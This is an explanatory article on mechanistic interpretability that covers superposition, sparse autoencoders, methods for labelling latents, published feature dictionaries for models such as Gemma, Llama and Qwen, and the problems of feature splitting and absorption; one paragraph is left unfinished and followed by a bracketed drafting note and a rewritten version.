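# Complete inventories of the features in a neural network and the links between them

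## What a complete inventory of a network would contain

A complete inventory of a neural network would list every meaningful thing the network represents, layer by layer, and record how each one acts on the others. Nobody has produced one for a large language model. Trying to build one is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a network computes by studying its internal numbers. Training sets those numbers automatically, and nobody labels them.

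In June 2022 the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compared a trained network to a compiled program whose source code is missing (*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*). The network's parameters correspond to the program's instructions, and the values it computes along the way correspond to the contents of memory. A line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for, and a parameter likewise means little to someone who does not know which two quantities it connects. An inventory would give the names of the variables and then the operations on them.

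Researchers want a complete inventory partly for safety, since it might reveal something dangerous in a model before the model acts on it. They are also drawn to the idea of a finished map, like the connectome that biologists draw of all the neurons and connections in a nervous system. Lately they have given this goal somewhat less priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes fully decomposing models into components and interactions as the historical focus of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, and reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

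### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformer language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any point as the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream's value at one layer for one token is an activation vector. It has hundreds of entries, or dimensions, in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

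Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, reading from the residual stream of one token and writing to the stream of another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately. It consists of many hidden units, called neurons. Each neuron reads a value from the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. The neuron then adds that number times one fixed vector to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) put it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

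Two facts about this design matter for making an inventory. First, the stream is crowded. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Second, the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. An engineer could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave identically. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives some reason to expect that a single neuron might mean something.

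### The first attempt, neuron by neuron

If every neuron stood for one concept, a complete inventory would be laborious but straightforward. Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* that fully interpreting a network would then be as tractable as characterising all its neurons and their connections. In 2020 the online journal Distill began a series of articles based on this possibility. The plan was to go through InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, one neuron at a time.

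The collaboration sorted the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into named families, each a set of neurons that detect small variations of the same thing. Each curve detector, for example, fires for a curve in a particular orientation, and together the curve detectors cover all orientations. A less predictable family was the high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side of an image patch and coarse texture on the other. They seem to help detect the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers suspected that some families were real divisions in the network and said that others were grouped for convenience.

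The evidence was strong in the best cases. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave seven separate arguments that the curve detectors detect curves. They tested the neurons on synthetic curves, rotated the images that made them fire, and replaced the learned weights with weights set by hand, which largely reproduced the original behaviour. They could also interpret the links between neurons. Simpler curve detectors of similar orientation excite each curve detector at every point along the curve, and those of the opposite orientation inhibit it.

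Neuron 4e:55 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite it, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts. These had nothing in common, which suggests the neuron isn't detecting some subtle likeness between cats and cars. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and they make both the features and the links between them harder to list. Olah and colleagues point out that a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 different connections. The problem looked worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

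At this point, much of the field stopped using neurons as the units of the inventory. But in October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the InceptionV1 evidence.

### Features as directions

The replacement unit was the feature, modelled as a direction in the space of activation vectors. A direction is a fixed combination of coordinates, and a single neuron is the special case with one coordinate. The idea predates transformers. In older models that gave each word a vector, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty.

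Bricken and colleagues write the working model as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

Here x is the activation vector for one token at one place in the network. The vector b is a constant baseline, and each d_i is a vector of length one that gives the direction of feature i. Both b and the d_i are the same for every input. The number f_i depends on the input and measures how strongly feature i is present, with zero meaning absent. The Σ adds up the contributions of all the features, and the ≈ allows for a remainder that the features leave unexplained. For a token in a sentence about restaurants in San Francisco, the f for "San Francisco" and the f for "food" might be large, a few others small, and many thousands zero. The d_i are the inventory's entries for that place in the network.

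The equation makes two assumptions, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes. Decomposability means that an activation vector splits into parts that can be understood independently. Linearity means that each part has its own direction and that the parts add together. Neither assumption determines what counts as a feature, and the paper acknowledges that a good definition is hard to find. If any function of the input counts, "cat plus car" is as much a feature as "cat", but if only properties that people understand count, the inventory omits any that the network has learned and people have not yet recognized. The paper tentatively defines features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron of their own. It describes this definition as slightly circular, and nobody can check it directly for a given model.

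Linearity is also only partly true. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a review of the evidence within a 2026 work on controlling models by adding directions to their activations, would be too grand a name for it, but

*[Drafting slip: delete the unfinished paragraph above, which begins "Linearity is also only partly true". The section continues here.]*

The assumption of linearity is also only partly true. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the strong claim that every feature has its own clean direction is almost certainly false for transformer language models. Some features lie along curved surfaces, and some share a direction, but many others behave roughly like directions over a useful range. An inventory built on the equation therefore relies on an approximation that is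 good for only some of its entries.

### More features than dimensions

A layer with n dimensions can hold at most n features if their directions must all be at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than this by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, which leaves room for far more than n features. A neuron that takes part in many of these directions will look polysemantic.

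For example, three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart, can represent three features in two dimensions. A set of active features is stored as the sum of their arrows. Each feature is read back by taking the dot product of that sum with the feature's arrow. An active feature adds 1 to its own dot product and −0.5 to each of the other two. ReLU, a common nonlinear function, then replaces negative results with zero.

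| Active features | Readouts before ReLU | Readouts after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the readout is perfect because all the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are active, each is read out at half strength. When all three are active, their arrows cancel and every readout is zero.

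How well the triangle works depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others, a network that stores two features exactly and ignores the third has an average squared error of p. The triangle has an error of 0.5 when two features are on and 3 when all three are, for an average of 1.5p²(1 + p). When each feature is on 1% of the time, the triangle's average error is 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for ignoring the third feature, which is more than sixty times larger. When each is on half the time, the triangle is slightly worse than ignoring the third feature. Small values of p are the relevant ones for language models, because most things a model might represent, such as a particular city or a particular programming error, are absent from nearly all text.

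Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained networks to represent five artificial features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions, however sparse the features were. Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, however, and say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

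For real language models the argument is less direct. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that a model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, before any abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. This shows that a model has more to represent than it has dimensions, but not how it handles the shortage. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats as direct evidence the millions of interpretable features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with far fewer dimensions. The inference seems sound only if those features belong to the model. They came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activation vectors into a few active parts, and its designers choose how many parts it may use.

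*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing a feature along a direction from making it accessible to the next layer. How many features fit in a layer depends on how many are active at once and how precisely the next layer must read them. The number of features in a layer may therefore be well defined only for a given tolerance for error.

### Entries, links and four demands

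A complete inventory would list the features in each layer and describe what activates each one and what it does in later layers. It would also list the links between features and how strongly each feature raises or lowers another. In InceptionV1, for example, separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other, and both feed a detector for dog heads in any pose. In a transformer, the links must also cover attention, since a feature active on one token can affect features on another.

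Bricken and colleagues expect a useful decomposition to meet three conditions: people can interpret when each feature is active, its downstream effects fit that interpretation, and the features explain a significant portion of what the layer does. Completeness requires more than this, and can be divided into four requirements.

A complete inventory should cover everything the network represents and uses. A list that explains most of a layer's behaviour may still omit the rare feature someone was looking for, and the omission will hardly change an average score.

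A complete inventory should also have one correct set of entries. If two researchers apply the same method to the same model and get different lists that fit equally well, both lists can be useful, but it is hard to say in what sense either is *the* inventory. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

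Descriptions have to hold on new inputs. Someone can easily write a label that fits twenty passages that activate an entry, so the label should also predict when the entry will and will not be active on text that was not used to write it, including text unlike the original sample.

Finally, the links should reflect what the network computes. Two features may be active together because one drives the other or because the things they represent tend to occur together, and telling these cases apart requires intervening on the network. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed testing whether someone understands a circuit by checking whether they can predict what changes when they edit its weights.

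These demands are hard to meet together. A printout of all of a model's neurons and weights is complete and unique, and it gives every connection exactly, but it doesn't describe what any neuron does. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 have excellent descriptions and well-tested links, but they are only a handful of neurons out of ten thousand.

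## How a sparse autoencoder lists the features of one layer

Researchers usually list the features of one layer by training a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, on that layer's activation vectors. The SAE learns to rebuild each vector from a few parts chosen from a very large set. Each part is called a latent, and the whole set is called a dictionary. A latent is only a candidate feature. Training gives it a direction in activation space, but researchers still have to find out what that direction represents, if anything.

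The SAE has to learn the directions d_i in the equation x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i and then work out the strengths f_i for each new vector. When there are more directions than dimensions, many combinations of strengths add up to the same vector, but the strengths can still be worked out if only a few are above zero for any one token. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is too slow to do at scale, so an SAE approximates it in a single step. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a more powerful method might recover features that the model itself cannot extract. An SAE has much the same structure as an MLP block, so it should be about as good at extracting features as the model is.

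### Collecting the activations

Researchers first run the model over a large body of text and record the activation vector for every token at one place in a layer. Each layer has several such places. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained separate SAEs on the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP and the residual stream after the MLP, so each layer has three lists of features.

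The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba left vectors of extreme length out of the training set for *Qwen-Scope* (2026) because these vectors made training unstable. Many of them belonged to the first token of a text. The resulting dictionaries are therefore unlikely to contain entries for whatever is special about those vectors.

An SAE with a larger dictionary needs more vectors to train on. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of distinct vectors, repeating vectors when they had fewer. In their longest runs, quality levelled off at 20 to 40 million distinct vectors for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, and at 160 to 320 million for one of about 128,000, so the number needed grew roughly in proportion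 to the size of the dictionary.

Quality here means the share of the variation in the vectors that the SAE reproduces, which rare features hardly affect. But an SAE can't learn a feature that never occurs in its training set. Koriagin and colleagues point out that if a feature is present on a fraction p of tokens, a set of U independent vectors misses it with probability (1 − p)^U. A set of 40 million vectors would miss a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens about 2% of the time, and one that occurs once in 100 million tokens about 67% of the time. Tokens from the same text aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. A dictionary could still reach its best quality score with many rare features missing, and the rare ones may be the most interesting for safety.

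### Encoding, decoding and the training loss

The basic SAE has two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of strengths, one for each latent:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of the vector:

x̂ = b_d + W_d f

The vector b_d is a constant baseline that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The matrix W_e has one row per latent, which the encoder uses to estimate how much of that latent the input vector contains. The encoder bias b_e raises or lowers the threshold for each latent, and the ReLU sets everything below the threshold to zero. The columns of W_d are the directions d_i, which are the entries of the dictionary.

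Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over the recorded vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the total activity of the latents multiplied by a weight λ, which the researchers choose. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

This example works through one activation vector, x = (4, 2.5), from a layer with two dimensions, using a dictionary of three latents. The latents' directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8), and the rows of the encoder are the same three vectors. The baseline is (1, 2), and the encoder bias is −0.5 for every latent.

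1. Subtracting the baseline leaves (3, 0.5).
2. The dot products with the three encoder rows are 3, 0.5 and −2.2.
3. Adding the bias gives 2.5, 0 and −2.7.
4. The ReLU replaces the negative number with zero, so the strengths are 2.5, 0 and 0.
5. The decoder computes (1, 2) + 2.5 × (1, 0) = (3.5, 2).

The reconstruction is off by 0.5 in each coordinate, for a squared error of 0.5. With λ = 1 the penalty is 2.5 and the loss is 3. Strengths of 3, 0.5 and 0 would rebuild the vector perfectly, but the penalty and the loss would both be 3.5. The penalty therefore leads the SAE to leave out the weak second latent, which is what the researchers want. As a side effect, it also makes the SAE understate the first latent, which really is present. Strengths of 3, 0 and 0 would give a more accurate reconstruction than 2.5, 0 and 0, but a higher loss of 3.25.

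The loss does not measure meaning, but researchers hope that sparse latents will match concepts, because a typical concept is also absent from most text. The loss also does not measure what later layers do with the vector, so an SAE could in principle list patterns in the text that the model never uses. To address this, McDougall and colleagues give a few of their SAEs a short second round of training, with an added reward for keeping the model's predictions unchanged when the reconstruction replaces the original vector.

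### Dead latents and newer designs

Some latents stop firing during training and never start again. A latent that is zero on every input contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the training signal cannot improve it. These dead latents count toward the dictionary's size but list no features, so that size can overstate the number of working entries. Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for dead latents and reset their encoder weights to match vectors that the SAE was rebuilding badly. The Qwen team instead added a loss term that discourages dead latents, and reports that almost all of its finished SAEs have a negligible number of them.

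Later designs change the rule that decides which latents are active.

- TopK SAEs address the understatement in the worked example by dropping the L1 penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths at full size.
- JumpReLU SAEs address the same fault without fixing the number of active latents per token: each latent has its own learned threshold, and a strength above it passes through unchanged.
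- Matryoshka SAEs address feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one general latent into several narrow ones, by training the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the vector on its own.

In the worked example, a TopK SAE with k = 1 and no encoder bias would give strengths of 3, 0 and 0 and halve the squared error to 0.25. A JumpReLU SAE with thresholds of 1 would do the same. It's less clear how well the Matryoshka design works. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page says it helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws, but McDougall and colleagues, who work at the same company, list it as an open problem whether the design resolves feature splitting.

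These choices affect what can appear in the list. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that fire often, and found that an aggressive version removes every latent active more than 10% of the time. If a model uses a feature present on a fifth of all tokens, a dictionary trained this way has to express it through several rarer latents. Researchers also have no agreed measure of which dictionary is better. Bricken and colleagues looked for one in 2023 and ended up combining several imperfect signals, including their own inspection of the latents. McDougall and colleagues report that there was still no consensus two years later.

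### The one-layer study of 2023

The study by Bricken and colleagues is the standard example of this method. They chose a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons, which they describe as the simplest language model they profoundly did not understand. A model this small probably has fewer features, and each feature acts on the output almost directly, which makes its effects easy to check. They recorded the outputs of the 512 neurons on 8 billion tokens and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of their analysis concerns one dictionary of 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 were dead, meaning they fired on none of 100 million test examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million. The researchers excluded both groups, which left 3,636 working latents.

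One of these entries is a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. When the researchers removed the latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron responds so specifically to Arabic script. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and when the researchers looked through the top 20 examples for every neuron, they found just one passage of Arabic script.

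The latent doesn't cover all Arabic text. In a random sample, it didn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a different latent did. So even in this favourable case, the dictionary splits what people would call one concept across several entries. In a larger dictionary, over a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

Bricken and colleagues had picked the Arabic latent because it was easy to test, so they also rated a wider sample. One of them scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which, looking at weak activations as well as strong ones. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where anything above about 8 seemed quite interpretable. The difference is large, but it rests on one person's judgment of 162 latents and neurons.

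An SAE might produce interpretable entries from any network that processes text, because text itself has structure. To test this, the researchers randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Many latents in that dictionary responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. This suggests that the richer entries from the original model reflect something it learned. However, an SAE will still find some interpretable entries, such as the single-token latents, in a network that has learned nothing.

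Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the layer's effect on prediction the dictionary captured. When they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With a dictionary of 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%. They warn that these percentages can be misleading. They expect a long tail of features, so each further percentage point would need more latents than the last, and the percentages include the contributions of latents that no one can interpret.

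### How the entries get their descriptions

Nobody can label thousands or millions of latents by hand. One alternative is to start from a concept and look for latents that match it. The Qwen team describes comparing each latent's average strength on texts with and without some property. The team also worked backwards from a failure, in which a model had mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. They ranked the latents by how active they were on that answer, found one for Chinese near the top, and suppressed that latent, which removed the Chinese text. These searches help with a specific problem, but they only find what someone thought to look for, so they can't label a whole dictionary.

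Researchers use a language model to label every entry. Bricken and colleagues showed Anthropic's model Claude passages in which a latent fired, along with how strongly it fired on each token, and asked for an explanation. They then gave Claude only the explanation and new passages, and asked it to predict how strongly the latent would fire on each token. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual strengths over 60 passages of nine tokens each. Claude scored significantly higher for latents than for neurons.

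Later pipelines often use an easier test. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues gave a language model some passages that activate a latent and some that don't, had it write an explanation, and had it sort a shuffled list of passages into the two groups. Latents that rarely activate tended to get better scores.

A description with a high score predicts something about a latent, but it can still be wrong in several ways.

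The description of a latent may be too broad or too narrow. One kind of test uses the description to sort passages into those that activate the latent and those that don't. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) explain in *Semantic Regexes* that such tests penalize narrow descriptions but pass slightly broad ones. Suppose a latent fires only on colour words in political names, such as "Green Party". The label "colour words" covers every passage that activates the latent, and random passages seldom contain a colour, so sorting by this label will give the right answer for nearly every passage. A second kind of test has a language model write new passages from the description and checks whether they activate the latent. This test catches the broad label but tends to pass narrow ones. A pipeline that uses only one kind of test will therefore tend to miss one kind of error.

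The description may also fit only the strongest activations. Some pipelines show the language model only a latent's top five or twenty passages, and Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when viewed this way. The Arabic latent has a milder version of this problem, because its label fits the strong activations far better than the weak ones.

Most scores also cover only what activates a latent, not what it does. Bricken and colleagues tested its effects separately by asking a model to pick out the tokens that the latent makes more likely, using only the explanation. The model was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. So descriptions based on what activates a latent carry some information about its outputs, but far from all of it.

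The most serious gap for an inventory may be that these tests use familiar text. Unless they noted otherwise, McDougall and colleagues ran their evaluations on text from the same distribution as the SAEs' training data. A good score therefore doesn't show that a description will hold on unusual inputs, where a safety researcher would most want to rely on it. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that many of the latents it presents are hard to interpret and that the company had no good way to check whether an interpretation is valid.

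A stricter test would replace a layer's real activations with the ones that a language model predicts from the descriptions, then measure how well the original model still works. This would test all the descriptions together. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a simple version, for 100,000 latents and a single text of 4,096 tokens, would cost $12,500 to $25,000. Language models have become much cheaper since then, but the test would still need many texts.

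### Explainers of 2025 and 2026

A recent approach from Boggust and colleagues keeps the same procedure but expresses the descriptions as semantic regexes, which are short formulas modelled on the search patterns programmers use. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all forms of a word, and a "field" matches any word in a category. Modifiers restrict the context or combine the pieces. A latent that fires on times of day followed by "p.m." is described as the field "time" followed by the symbol "p.m.".

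Boggust and colleagues compared these formulas with two common methods of writing plain-English descriptions, using dictionaries for the small open models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The formulas were about as accurate and shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for the plain-English methods. They were also more consistent, which is the most relevant result for an inventory. When the researchers described the same latent several times from different samples of its passages, the formulas were identical 33.6% of the time, while the plain-English methods gave identical wording 12.2% and 0% of the time. This makes duplicates easier to find, although two thirds of the comparisons still produced different formulas. Some of the plain-English differences are presumably just changes of wording.

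In another test, 24 AI experts wrote phrases meant to activate a latent, along with a near miss that would not. The experts did as well or better with the formulas on 9 of 12 latents. Formulas did worse when they left out too much. For example, one latent responds to days of the week in full sentences, but people who saw only the field "days of the week" wrote "Monday" on its own, which barely activated it.

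*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes latents without using example passages. It adds a latent's decoder direction to the internal activations of a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe that direction in words. Once trained, the model can describe a new latent without anyone running a large body of text through the network. It can also describe latents from a different dictionary for the same layer.

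To measure accuracy, Meng and colleagues counted how often a second language model judged that the new description agreed with an existing one from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts public dictionaries. Their best version used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 48,000 training examples. Its descriptions agreed with the references for 52.3% of 1,000 randomly chosen latents with reasonably good references, 56.1% of another 1,000 that met a stricter standard, and 80.5% of 200 latents from the beginning of the dictionary, where Matryoshka training puts the more general entries. Without training on the 48,000 examples, the same model scored below 3% on all three sets. Agreement was much lower for later layers and smaller models, in one case below 5%.

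Meng and colleagues stress that a description can agree with the reference without being correct, because the references themselves come from example passages. A new description can also disagree with the reference because it is better. In one case the reference read "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new description was "forever", the token that activated the latent most strongly in every passage. But the model learned from references of the same kind, and it may have learned their mistakes too. For now it looks more useful as a low-compute second opinion than as a replacement.

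A third approach uses no dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe a whole activation vector in ordinary text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. This gives a readable account of what a model represents at one moment, and the team used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It doesn't produce a list of entries that someone could count or search for gaps.

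### The published catalogues

Since 2024, companies and academic groups have published dictionaries for much larger models than the one-layer transformer of 2023. The first dictionaries for commercial models, those for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, each cover a single place in the network. Google DeepMind (2024) then released *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 SAEs that together cover every layer and sublayer of two of its open models. *Llama Scope* (2024) did the same for one of Meta's models with 256 SAEs. Later releases are Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) and the Qwen team's dictionaries for its own company's models.

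| Model | Layers covered | Number of latents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | One | Millions | 2024 |
| GPT-4 | One | 16 million | June 2024 |
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | Every layer | More than 30 million in total | July 2024 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Every layer | 32,000 or 128,000 per SAE | October 2024 |
| Gemma 3 (five sizes, 270M to 27B) | Every layer | 16,000 or 256,000 per SAE; up to 1 million at four layers | December 2025 |
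| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 (seven models, up to 35B) | Every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 per SAE | May 2026 |

Developers have had to choose between covering every layer and having millions of latents per layer, and no catalogue in the table does both. The GPT-4 dictionary has 16 million latents but covers only one place in the model. The catalogue for Qwen3.5-27B covers all 64 layers but has only about 80,000 latents per layer, or about 5 million in total. *Gemma Scope 2* has SAEs with a million latents only for the residual stream at four layers of each model. The catalogues that cover every layer are for open models of at most 35 billion parameters.

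The totals also count some concepts more than once. Researchers train a separate SAE for each layer, and when McDougall and colleagues tried to combine dictionaries from several layers, they found latents in different layers that represented more or less the same concept. The separate dictionaries don't record which latents correspond across layers, or how a latent in one layer affects a latent in the next.

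Researchers continue to release new dictionaries. Neuronpedia now lets users search over 50 million latents and other vectors, and its newer releases include SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3, several of them by one researcher, David Chanin. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, from the Google DeepMind team that produced the largest open catalogues, says that the team has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, although it released hundreds more of them at the same time.

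## Whether the list has one correct set of entries

Each published dictionary comes from one training run, at a size its makers chose, and another run or size might give different entries. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, offer a standard for a correct list. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no rival versions), complete (it leaves out no necessary feature) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). Some researchers hoped that SAE latents would meet this standard if the dictionary was large enough. The evidence so far is mostly against this, at least for SAEs as people now train them.

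### Splitting

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco. In its place, the second has two narrower latents and the largest has eleven. None of these lists is wrong about San Francisco. The single latent is more convenient for finding texts about the city, and the eleven for telling which aspect of it a text mentions.

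Splitting does little harm if someone can find all the pieces. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B in which one latent fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on those that begin with a capital "L". Together they cover the tokens that a single "starts with L" latent would. To find such splits, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the one latent that best predicted the letter, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent clearly improved the classifier, they counted a split.

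Larger dictionaries also contain entries that are not parts of any entry in the smaller ones. Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents about earthquakes near those about San Francisco in the two larger dictionaries, but found nothing related to earthquakes among the nearest latents in the smallest.

### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues found a worse problem while studying how SAEs represent first letters, a task they picked because the right answer is known for every token. Latent 6510 in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B looks like a detector for tokens that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how often a detector is right when it fires with how many of the cases it should catch it does catch. But it doesn't fire on the token "short", although the model can spell that word.

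A different latent, number 1085, fires on "short" and its variants. Its component along the "starts with S" direction is about a fifth as large as that of latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes about the same amount of "starts with S". Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the letter. When the researchers removed its "starts with S" component first, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

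The sparsity penalty favors absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one, and the vector for the word "short" is their sum. A dictionary with one latent for each direction reconstructs the vector with both latents active at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the second latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the vector alone at a strength of √2, or about 1.41, with the "starts with S" latent inactive. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second dictionary has the lower penalty.

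Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the more specific feature was present. The features were sparse and had clean directions in both experiments, so the hierarchy caused the failure.

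For an inventory, absorption is worse than splitting because the entry looks correct. Most passages that activate latent 6510 fit its label, and the label doesn't indicate the exceptions. Chanin and colleagues worry about absorption in latents that people might use to detect bias or deception. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. First letters may be an unusually bad case, since every word belongs to one of 26 general categories and many words have their own latents. But the measurement counts only cases where a single latent takes over completely, so it probably misses some.

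### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues wanted to know how much of a larger dictionary is new and how much is a finer version of what a smaller one already contains. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each, on one layer of GPT-2 Small and developed a procedure called SAE stitching to compare them.

1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the closest direction in the smaller one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
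2. If the best similarity was below 0.7, they classed the latent as novel. Otherwise they classed it as a reconstruction latent.
3. They added the novel latents to the smaller SAE one at a time and measured the reconstruction error.
4. They swapped the reconstruction latents for the latents they resembled in the smaller SAE, group by group, because simply adding them would count the same information twice.

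Both kinds of change reduced the error on average, and the researchers could use them to go from 768 latents to 12,288 through a series of intermediate dictionaries. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". When it is active, the smaller SAE's error rises by about twice as much as the larger one's, so the smaller SAE seems to be missing something. The count depends on the threshold for a close match, which the researchers set after looking at the data and lowered to 0.4 for two dictionaries from *Gemma Scope*. But finding any useful novel latents is enough to show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete.

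Some reconstruction latents each resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which simple splitting would not produce. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and needs two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary of nine latents can have one for each combination and needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, although the six are more basic units. A larger dictionary can therefore be more complete but less atomic.

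To test whether real latents are combinations like "blue square", the researchers trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE learned to reconstruct each direction from about four of its own 2,304 latents, called meta-latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size.

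This is good evidence that the directions have shared parts, but weaker evidence that the model builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. The meta-SAE accounts for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Related concepts also tend to have similar directions. Templeton and colleagues found that the latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio were close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The direction for Einstein might therefore point partly towards "scientist" even if later layers use it as a single unit.

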